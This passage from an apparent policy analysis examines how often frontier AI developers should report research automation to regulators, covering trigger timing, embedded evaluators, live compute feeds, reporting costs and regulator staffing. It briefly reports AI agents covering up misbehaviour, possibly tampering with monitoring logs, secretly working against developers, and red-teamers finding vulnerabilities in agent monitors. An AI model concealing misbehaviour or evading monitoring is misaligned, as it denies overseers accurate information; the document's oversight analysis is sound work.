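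Of these four, the best trigger is when a company starts using a new model internally, because this has a clear date and doesn't require anyone to estimate a trend. But research can also speed up when a company gives an existing model more work or less supervision, and only the measures of autonomous work and human review would detect that.

### When the four days begin

Suppose the invented company spends 21 days after January 10 confirming that its faster pace is real, and ARI's four business days start only then. Four business days usually take six calendar days because they span a weekend, so the report arrives on February 6, 27 days after the change.

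| Report | Filed | Days since the change | Progress since the change, in days at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four business days from the change | January 16 | 6 | 24 |
| Four business days from confirmation | February 6 | 27 | 108 |
| Monthly | March 2 | 51 | 204 |
| Quarterly | April 30 | 110 | 440 |

Under the discovery rule, the company would report 24 days before a monthly schedule required it to, and 83 days before a quarterly one. But if confirmation took 85 days, the time METR took to assess Anthropic's pace and publish the result, the report would arrive on April 11, after the monthly report and only 19 days before the quarterly one.

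ARI's plan is inconsistent about when the four days begin. Its main text counts them from the discovery of a material shift, but its summary table counts them from the shift itself. In the January case, the difference is 21 days. Counting from the shift is stricter, but can be unreasonable for a gradual trend, because a company may not know about the trend until weeks after it begins.

Securities law has the same difficulty. Many of the events on Form 8-K, such as a change of auditor, have an obvious date. For a cybersecurity incident, the four days begin when the company determines that the incident is material. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but "unreasonable" is open to argument. A sudden rise in research automation is closer to a cybersecurity incident, because the developer would have to judge when the rise was large enough to report.

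One remedy is for a regulator to require companies to calculate a few measures every week and file a report within four business days if any of them crosses a set limit. If the first weekly figure after January 10 showed the change, the report would arrive by January 23. A company could still dispute what the figure meant, but only after filing.

A company could also send a short preliminary report at the first sign of a change and confirm or withdraw it later. ARI's protection for good-faith corrections would make this less risky. But early reports would also produce more false alarms, so they should include the underlying figures, not only a warning.

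People outside the company could have their own reporting duty. Baker Botts describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review developers and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These reports wouldn't depend on the company deciding that something was wrong, though they would still depend on when the evaluator looked. A doubling of research speed would probably not count as an imminent risk by itself.

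### Slow drift and silence

Small gains can add up without setting off a trigger, as with the model that its developer retrained daily. A lower limit would catch them but would also cause more false alarms. The regulator could instead measure every rise from the level in the last event-triggered report. If the limit were 10 points and the autonomous share of work rose by three points a month, a report would be due after four months. A rule that compared each quarterly filing only with the previous one would never require an event-triggered report, because the share would rise by just nine points between filings.

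Quarterly reports would show the drift even if no event triggered a report. They would also limit the damage when a company argues that a change isn't reportable, because the figures would still have to appear in the next quarterly report.

An official who receives no event-triggered report from a company can't be sure that nothing has changed. The company may have failed to look, decided that a change wasn't material, or hidden it. An engineer can conclude more from a sensor that reliably reports whenever a quantity passes a limit, because no report means that the quantity is still within the limit.

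As an example with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a reportable change happened last quarter. If the company would fail to report such a change half the time, silence lowers the official's estimate only to about 5 percent. If the company had to report every quarter and its reports would miss such a change only 10 percent of the time, a report showing no change would lower the estimate to about 1 percent.

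A periodic report could have this effect because it forces the company to make a statement. Under ARI's plan, the company could face penalties for reporting a figure it knew was false. Without regular reports, a company could more easily defend its silence by saying it had judged the change immaterial.

Officials still need some way to check what companies file. Criticizing SB 53 as a model for federal law, ARI points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If reporting is voluntary, officials can infer even less when a company reports nothing. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

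### Notice before a model is trained or used

Companies plan some changes in advance and could report them before making them. This would remove the delay instead of shortening it. If the invented company had been required to give two weeks' notice before using a new model for research, the regulator would have heard about the model on December 27. The notice could describe the model's test results, permissions and planned work.

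The regulator would not have learned that research was about to speed up fourfold, because the company might not have known that itself. Advance notice therefore works best when paired with a later report on what happened after the model went into use. Advance notice also doesn't help with unplanned events, such as a break-in or an existing model turning out to be more useful than expected.

Notice before training would arrive earlier than notice before internal use, perhaps by months, but would contain less information. Before training, a company knows how much computing power it plans to use but can only predict what the model will be able to do. Notice before internal use can include test results. To keep companies from starting with a small trial and quietly expanding it, a rule could also require notice before a model gets new powers, such as permission to launch training runs.

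The EU's AI Act requires limited advance notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's computing threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The Commission can therefore find out early that a large model is coming, but not how the company will use it in its own research.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put safety and security protocols in place before they started to train a model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer could have met this requirement without telling the state when training would begin.

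OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but on August 21, 2026, its global affairs team used a LinkedIn post to ask California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack a month earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post as calling for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

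The request followed the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside California's disclosure requirements, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. When OpenAI published its request, California's legislative session had only days left, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the changes did not pass.

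A company would have to watch for serious incidents while training a model or using one internally, but it would not have to tell California beforehand. This monitoring could shorten the longest delay in the 2026 cases, which was the time companies took to notice what their agents had done. But OpenAI's definition covers only threats to other organisations' security, so a company would still not have to report that its research had suddenly become four times as fast.

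## Could standing access or live data replace filings?

A regulator that relies on filings learns only what a company has noticed and decided to report. With standing access, outsiders can look for themselves, either as examiners inside the company or through agreed measurements that its computers send the regulator automatically. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside examiners in, but the companies chose the examiners, who do not work for a government. No developer appears to send a regulator live data yet.

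### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. The first step of his plan was for companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and see much of what its staff see. He wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

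Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks go too far, without revealing what was removed.

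Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The company's list of what they may see, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. But Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short. Transluce has six weeks, and Apollo's team of six has four months. The evaluators have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain staff. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses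 only internally.

None of the four projects is about the speed of research. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. One of these teams might notice that research had sped up, but only by chance. METR has measured the pace of research at Anthropic, but it began that study two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the study can't show how quickly the team would notice a new change.

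### Examiners who would answer to the government

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners report to the government, while neither Reuters nor Clubic describes any duty for METR to tell a government what it finds. Officials might have to wait for the published report and read it with redactions.

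ARI proposes that a dedicated team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, review each developer's safety practices while other federal teams test its models. ARI wants both because tests can show that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, while an examination can show that the company never ran the tests. They would cover five areas of risk, including research automation.

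Under ARI's plan, examiners would immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither federal standards nor the company's own framework addressed. Senior officials could then halt the activity, though their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI would still require quarterly and event-triggered filings. Officials could use these to compare the same figures across companies, which is hard to do with examiners' notes, and examiners could check the company's records if a filing looked wrong.

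The voluntary accord that President Trump presented on September 29 is much vaguer. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC notes that nobody has settled who will pay these outsiders, what they will see or whom they will report to. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can satisfy the accord with short projects whose scope the company has to approve.

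Anthropic's draft bill would legally require outside evaluation, but the reviews would be periodic. That makes them closer to audits than to standing access, because a change just after one review could go unseen until the next. The company confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. With a judge's approval, the federal government could block a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. AFP doesn't mention the duty, described by Baker Botts, to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

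The draft would override some state laws, including some in California. If it overrode the rule on quarterly summaries, outside evaluation would replace a filing, and officials could get fewer regular reports than they do now. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not convinced that the draft was better than no new law, given how much state law it would override. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

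### What a live feed could carry

The software that assigns chips to jobs can record how much computing power each job uses. A company could label its jobs by purpose, such as training a model, running research agents or serving customers, and send the regulator daily totals. It could also send the number of agents running and the share of AI-written changes that a person reviewed. Nobody would have to write a report or decide whether a change was material. A daily feed broken down by model would have shown within days that OpenAI shifted computing power away from Astra in August.

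The company would still choose how to label its computing jobs. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and reports that research agents use 20,000 of them. It could hide growth by labelling some of the agents' jobs as "testing", but the categories would still have to add up to 100,000. An examiner could check a random sample of the jobs labelled "testing" to see what they were. If one in ten of those jobs had the wrong label, a sample of 50 would include at least one mislabelled job 99.5 percent of the time. This check needs someone with access to the company's records, so a feed works better with examiners than alone.

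Agent counts can mislead too. A company that replaced 30,000 agents with 10,000 much faster ones might do more research even though its count fell by two thirds. The count is useful only when reported together with the computing power the agents use.

The agents might also tamper with the data. According to its *Updates* page, METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It said companies should protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. A feed would have to draw on logs that the agents can't edit.

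Test results don't suit a live feed because someone has to choose the tasks, elicit the model's best performance and check whether it cheated. Outside evaluations before a release have lasted from less than a week to more than 20 business days. A company could add each score to the feed when it was ready, but the model might have changed by then.

Judgements about risk are even less suitable, because they depend on an argument, not just figures. METR's objections to Anthropic's February risk report were largely about its reasoning. A feed can also look reassuring when the safeguard behind it is weak. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, and METR published similar results in October.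 A feed showing that the monitors had checked every action would not have revealed those vulnerabilities.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders would see | How often | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Continuously | Anthropic and the public |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, data and staff | During short projects | OpenAI and, in part, the public |
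| ARI's examiners | Safety practices, models and records | Continuously | Federal government |
| White House accord | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | What evaluators need for a review | Periodically | Commerce Department, within 72 hours if a risk is imminent |
| Live feed | Computing use, running agents and review rates | Daily or more often | Regulator |

### Sharing models or research with rivals

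Under two more radical proposals, competitors would get information directly. One, called internal model transparency, would require a company that began using a model internally to offer it to researchers at other AI companies as well. Rivals would learn of the model almost at once, and their safety teams could test it. The main aim is to weaken the incentive to automate research, since a company could no longer keep the resulting advantage to itself.

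The proposal would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could catch up. A company might also offer rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price. Checking for this would take more technical expertise than the US government now has. Companies would also still want strong coding models, which bring in a lot of revenue. And a regulator couldn't tell from access to a model how much of its developer's research the model is doing.

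AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for governing AI, goes further and calls for companies to disclose every new algorithmic idea to the public immediately. This would help outsiders understand how to make AI safe, and it would reduce the incentive to race. But officials would have to monitor an enormous range of work, and the plan depends on a sweeping international agreement, which a government that wants fresher information next year can't wait for.

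### Secrets, independence and access

AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the safeguards under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching evaluators would make leaks harder, but staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. METR has a team embedded at Anthropic and blocks access to that team's work even for METR researchers on other Anthropic projects.

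METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes technical safeguards. For example, staff can log in to most services only from approved devices and can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

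It is harder to protect a secret that is also evidence of risk, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. A government examiner could show such evidence to officials without publishing it. That is a strong argument for ARI's approach, although the government would then have to protect the secrets.

Examiners can also grow too close to the companies they examine. METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, according to its *Featured Research* page, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on companies for access to their models, and it could lose that access by offending them. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi says its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

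ARI would rotate examiners, restrict moves between examiner jobs and jobs at the companies, and pay any private examiners through a fund run by the regulator. With rotation, though, each new examiner has to learn how the company works while its systems keep changing. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* prefers private examiners under federal oversight, arguing that governments struggle to recruit experts and adopt technology. The essay accepts that companies might capture these private bodies, or that the examiners' work might become box-checking. ARI's rules seem a reasonable safeguard against capture, but they would require legislation.

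Without a law, access also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI fired three employees this autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, examiners will learn less from frightened staff. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A law could guarantee access to records and protect whistleblowers, but it couldn't make employees talk.

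Standing access also gives examiners a lot of material to review. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up. He is probably right about a full audit, but the monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI show that one or two people with a narrow question can find real weaknesses in three weeks. Whether research has sped up is a narrow enough question to give to one examiner.

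Officials would still have to analyse live data. If they analysed a daily feed once a month and took ten days over it, their information would be 25 days old on average. Automatic alerts could help, but they can go off by chance. Suppose a regulator tracks four measures at each of five companies, and each measure has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day. That makes 73 false alarms a year. Requiring two unusual days in a row would reduce this to fewer than one a year if the days were independent. But today's computing use usually resembles yesterday's, so the real number would be somewhere in between.

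### An examiner at the invented company

Suppose an examiner working inside the company whose pace quadruples on January 10 notices the change within a week, though nobody has measured how long this would take. How soon the regulator finds out then depends on whom the examiner is allowed to tell.

| Route | Regulator hears | Days since the change | Progress since the change, in days at the old pace |
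|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner tells the regulator the same day | January 17 | 7 | 28 |
| Examiner has 72 hours to tell the regulator | January 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Monthly report, no examiner | March 2 | 51 | 204 |
| Examiner can only publish, 64 days later | March 22 | 71 | 284 |

The 64-day figure comes from METR's four-company pilot. A report on one company should take less time, but an examiner whose only power is to publish could easily be slower than a monthly filing. The 72-hour route also depends on a law that covers faster research, which Anthropic's draft probably doesn't.

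After the examiner's warning, the regulator would still need figures to know how large the change was. A live feed could supply some of them the same day. Without a feed, the regulator would have to demand an early filing.

The examiner might also take longer than a week. With a one-in-four chance of noticing the change in any given week, the examiner would take four weeks on average, and there would be a 10 percent chance of still not having noticed it after eight weeks, on March 7. A company that files monthly would have reported the figures five days earlier.

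## What does more frequent reporting cost developers?

Filing twelve reports a year instead of four doesn't necessarily cost three times as much, because a company pays some costs only once.

Most of the expense of collecting data comes at the start, when a company has to define its measures, label its computing jobs and build software to add up the results. After that, producing another month's figures costs little. Test scores are an exception, because someone has to run the tests again on each new model.

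Each report needs another review by lawyers and senior staff. If a false statement can lead to penalties, lawyers will want to read each report, and the executive who approves it will want to know where the numbers came from.

The risk from leaks grows too, though not in proportion to the number of reports, because a thief who broke into a regulator's files would get all of them at once, and the old ones would be worth less than the latest. But frequent reports reveal more detail. A monthly total for computing power might show when a large training run began, which a half-yearly total could hide. Similarly, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal to let listed companies report financial results every six months instead of every three, notes that six-month totals can hide details useful to competitors.

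Finally, managers may change what the company does to make the next report look better. This could cost more than all the paperwork.

### Hours and dollars

The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that a quarterly report on Form 10-Q takes about 180 hours, with a company's own staff doing 75% of the work and outside professionals doing the rest at $600 an hour. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC values staff time at $616 an hour, which brings the cost to about $110,000 per report. Companies file three a year, because the annual report covers the last quarter, so the yearly cost is about $330,000.

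The SEC expects a half-yearly report to cost $132,000, only 20 percent more than a quarterly report, although it covers twice as long a period. If this is right, each report costs a fixed $88,000 plus $22,000 for every quarter it covers. The table applies these figures to other schedules, for a company whose reports together cover the whole year. The ages in the table come from the earlier formula, with 30 days to prepare each report.

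| Schedule | Cost per year | Share of $500 million in revenue | Average age of the newest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | $176,000 | 0.04% | 213 days |
| Quarterly | $440,000 | 0.09% | 75 days |
| Monthly | $1.1 million | 0.23% | 45 days |
| Weekly | $4.7 million | 0.93% | 34 days |

Even a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold could afford monthly reports at these prices. ARI's plan has no revenue threshold but sets a minimum training spend of $100 million, and monthly reports would add about 1 percent to that minimum.

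The more often developers report, the more it costs to make the information one day fresher. Moving from yearly to quarterly reports costs about $1,900 for each day it takes off the information's average age. Moving from quarterly to monthly costs about $23,000 per day removed, and moving from monthly to weekly costs about $300,000.

These figures are rough. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the SEC asked the public whether it was reasonable. The $110,000 is an average over thousands of companies of all sizes, and a report on research automation would need different work from a financial one. If the research report cost ten times as much, monthly reports would cost the smallest covered company 2.3 percent of its revenue and a developer with $20 billion in revenue less than 0.1 percent.

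Companies may also be paying part of the cost already. The SEC points out that lenders often demand quarterly or even monthly figures whatever the law requires, so some companies that stop filing quarterly reports will save less than the $198,000 a year it estimates. *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, also says that the main costs remain, such as closing the books, outside review and managers' time. Anthropic already rates its research tasks every month, so the only added cost of filing those ratings monthly would be legal review.

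Estimates for prompt reports vary much more. When the SEC adopted its four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents in 2023, it estimated professional costs of $16 million a year across all companies. One commenter had estimated up to $523 million at the start and $308 million a year after that. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the rule, wrote in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* that the commenter's figure might be too high, because the SEC had since narrowed the rule, but that the SEC's was probably too low. Spread over 6,000 companies, even $308 million a year is only about $50,000 each. Neither estimate gives the cost for a company that has several incidents in one year.

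### Do frequent reports make managers short-sighted?

A manager who spends on a project that will pay off in five years lowers this quarter's profit. If investors see the lower profit and sell, the share price falls, which may hurt the manager. In a survey of about 400 executives cited by the SEC, 78 percent were willing to sacrifice at least a little long-term value to make earnings look smoother.

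Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) looked for this effect in US companies between 1950 and 1970, when companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. According to the SEC's summary, they found that more frequent reporting was associated with an economically large fall in investment, and that short-sighted management was the best explanation. Fu and colleagues (2020) found that more frequent reporting also reduced innovation.

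But an earlier paper by Fu and colleagues (2012), using data from 1951 to 1973, found a benefit. Companies that reported more often could raise money from shareholders more cheaply, even when the law required them to report that often. Cheaper capital should encourage investment, so if both results hold, the pressure on managers must have outweighed this effect. The SEC warns against reading too much into either result because markets and technology have changed enormously since 1973.

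Britain introduced mandatory quarterly reporting in 2007 and relaxed the requirement in 2014. A 2017 study for the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, found that the 2007 change had no statistically significant effect on companies' investment decisions, though more analysts began to follow the companies. After 2014, companies that stopped publishing quarterly reports lost some of their analyst coverage.

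However, the British reports were much less detailed than American ones. Companies only had to explain important events and describe their finances in general terms, and many gave no sales or earnings figures. Investors can't punish a manager for a number they never see, so the British result doesn't show that detailed quarterly figures are harmless.

Studies elsewhere also disagree. In the European Union, companies that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports manipulated their operations more, for example by overproducing or cutting optional spending. In Singapore, researchers compared companies on either side of the threshold for mandatory quarterly reporting. They found no sign of short-sighted investment, but smaller companies lost value and investors gained no clear benefit.

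The evidence is too mixed to rule out harm from frequent public reports. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of the pressure that could cause this harm, because investors wouldn't see the figures and the share price couldn't react to them. Some pressure could return if lenders or large investors demanded copies, or if a company published its best figures to attract money.

A company that expected trouble from a regulator over a steep rise in research automation might delay work until after a cut-off date. It would gain less by doing this if reports were more frequent. In the earlier example, postponing a model switch by three days added 88 days to the time between the switch and its disclosure in a quarterly report. With monthly reports, it would add only 27 days.

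Developers that report confidentially also miss the main reward that listed companies get for reporting. Openness can make a company's shares easier to sell and its capital cheaper, so some companies would report quarterly even if they didn't have to. The SEC acknowledges that even a listed company will tend to ignore how its choice of schedule affects everyone else. This is a good reason to be wary of California's flexible schedule, because the developer bears the costs of reporting while the public gets most of the benefit.

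### The US move towards half-yearly reports

ARI and others want quarterly reports from AI developers, but in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each listed company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. President Trump had suggested the idea in both of his terms. Listed US companies filed half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970 and have filed quarterly ones since.

The SEC estimates that about 20 percent of companies would switch to half-yearly reports. That is far below the 75 percent of 183 listed companies that told the stock exchange Nasdaq in 2019 that half-yearly reports would benefit them or their investors. The SEC thinks many companies would keep the quarterly schedule because investors or lenders expect it or because it is customary in their industry. Companies that switched could still announce quarterly results on Form 8-K, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*.

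Investors have mostly opposed the change. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three groups, including the CFA Institute and the Investment Adviser Association, warned that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients. The change was still a proposal on November 23, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects the SEC to finalize some of its pending rules in early 2027, but doesn't say whether this will be one of them.

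The SEC's reasoning applies poorly to AI developers. Most listed companies announce their earnings before they file the quarterly report, and one study the SEC cites found that share prices reacted to the report only when there had been no earlier announcement. Many quarterly reports therefore repeat what investors already know. A regulator who wants to know how much of a company's research is done by AI usually has no earlier announcement, particularly if the company does not release its best models.

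### Reporting in the middle of an emergency

A commenter on the cybersecurity rule objected that having to file a public report within four business days would take some of a company's best security staff away from containing the damage in the first days after a break-in. Peirce raised the same objection in her SEC dissent. She also feared that attackers would learn from a public report how much the company knew. With so little time to write, a company might give investors vague or wrong information, or report trivial incidents to be safe.

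A confidential report wouldn't tip off attackers in the same way, but the other problems remain. Diverting staff is a serious problem if only a handful of people understand what an AI agent did, because those same people have to stop the incident. A short first notice, which Illinois will accept, would help because someone outside the response team could write it from the team's notes. OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case is another reason not to wait for a full account.

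The objection is much weaker when developers are reporting a rise in research speed. Such a rise doesn't require an immediate shutdown, and the staff who measure research automation are probably not the ones who respond to security breaches.

Peirce also complained that companies would face overlapping reporting duties. Under a separate federal law, companies that run critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Congress had set up a council to harmonise such rules, and she accused the SEC of going ahead anyway.

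AI developers will face something similar in 2027, when quarterly summaries will be due in three states. If one document satisfies all three, the second and third copies will cost little. If each state requires different contents, a company will have to prepare three sets. Based on the SEC's figures, this would cost $1.3 million a year, more than the $1.1 million for a single set of monthly reports, yet the three sets would contain no newer information than one set of quarterly reports. Developers who complain about overlapping state rules therefore have a good argument for a common form, but not for fewer reports.

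### What to report, and how often

Strauss and colleagues think the debate should focus more on the relevance and depth of disclosures than on their frequency. They would also have companies treat more kinds of events as material. They share the worry that companies will time decisions around fixed reporting dates.

Data on AI-related Form 8-K filings show that companies can file a great deal without revealing much about risk. The dataset covers 7,856 filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters such as partnerships, licences and financial results. Safety rarely came up, although the full text of the filings had not yet been analysed. Amazon made 14 of the filings, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each made about a dozen or fewer.

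Strauss and colleagues are also more positive than Peirce about the cybersecurity rule. They say that companies absorbed it "with ease" because earlier SEC guidance had prepared them, though they give no cost figures. They add that disclosures have become faster and easier to compare. If they are right about the guidance, a regulator could reduce the burden on AI developers at little expense by publishing its definitions a year before the first report is due, so that companies can build their systems once.

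An earlier version of the argument, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), adds that companies already monitor many of the figures that could trigger a report. Its examples include harmful outputs and the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. These figures measure products, but Anthropic's monthly ratings and OpenAI's counts of agent hours show that developers track research automation too. An internal figure can be rough, but a company must be able to defend one it files under threat of penalty, so most of the extra cost would come from checking the figures.

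Strauss and colleagues are right that reporting a useless figure every month doesn't make it useful. But they are mainly concerned with how AI affects a company's business, and for that an annual account plus prompt notice of incidents may be enough. A thorough annual report on research automation would still be out of date within months if progress kept doubling every four months. Better reports and more frequent reports both take staff time, but a company can report more often with the same staff if each report is shorter. The SEC considered shortening the quarterly report instead of making it less frequent, but preferred to give companies a choice of schedule. For AI developers, it makes more sense to shorten the reports and keep them frequent, because a few figures on computing power and human review lose their value faster than a long description of safety policies.

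### Reports written by AI

Developers could have their own models write the reports. Suppose staff spend half of the 180 hours for a quarterly report on collecting information and drafting, and half on review. Four reports a year take 720 hours. Twelve would take 2,160 hours if people did everything, or 1,080 staff hours if AI did all of the collecting and drafting. Monthly reports would then still take 50% more staff time than quarterly reports written by people. Review would become the bottleneck, as it already has for code at Anthropic.

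A company could save more by letting AI review the reports as well, but this would make the reports less reliable. If the same model does the research, rates how much of it AI did, drafts the report and checks the draft, one blind spot can affect every step. The model might also cover up misbehaviour, and METR has warned that AI systems are starting to do this.

A polished draft can also contain little information. Peirce's SEC dissent cites research finding that after the SEC published guidance on cyber risks in 2011, companies' descriptions of those risks became more alike and closer to the SEC's own wording. Shareholders learned more from the distinctive descriptions. A language model asked for a report that will satisfy a regulator could easily produce the same kind of text every month.

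More reports also mean more chances for error. If reviewers missed a serious mistake in one report out of 20, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be 19 percent for a company filing quarterly and 46 percent for a company filing monthly. But the company filing monthly could correct the mistake in its next report after 30 days instead of 90.

Quarterly financial reports have two safeguards that would suit AI-drafted reports. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each report, and an outside accountant must review the figures, though less thoroughly than in the annual audit. A developer could have a fixed program calculate its figures from logs that its agents can't edit, and use AI only to draft the explanation. An executive would then certify the report, and an outside auditor could recalculate a sample of the figures once a year. Each month, staff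 would mainly have to explain the figures that had changed.

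## Can regulators read frequent filings and act in time?

Developers could produce monthly reports, but the offices that receive them are much smaller than the companies that write them. California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports and quarterly summaries under SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's May *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the proposal with the recommendation "approve as budgeted". The whole office has 1,914 positions, according to the committee's account of the same budget, and most of its money goes to grants and disaster funding.

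The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. The department's 2025 request for eight people covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That team could sue a company for filing late, but it might struggle to tell whether a summary was technically sound.

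The Office of Emergency Services has had one specialist, Michael Chen, since June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) employs him and places him in the office. He is well qualified, having helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents when he worked at METR. His duties include automated AI research and companies' assessments of internal use (CCST, 2026), but he also has to advise on cyber defence and coordinate with other agencies.

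Closer supervision would cost far more. California's Legislative Analyst's Office examined a proposed ballot measure under which the state would review companies' protection plans, evaluate planned expansions of AI capabilities and issue emergency orders. It estimated that this would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees and penalties. Even $20 million would be more than 30 times the sum proposed for the Office of Emergency Services.

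### Washington and Brussels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and advises the rest of the government. Developers don't have to file regular reports with it. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that competes with Anthropic's draft, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours.

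IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and says that managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. It earlier called for a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

It also argues that CAISI's independence matters more than its size. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and could place its own staff inside AI companies. The direct line could save time and cost little. In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days, and most of that delay had nothing to do with how many analysts Australia employed.

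The EU AI Office is much larger than California's team. According to the European Commission, it had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models. The office also funds research, promotes the use of AI and helps apply the rest of the AI Act.

### Why a busy office holds old information

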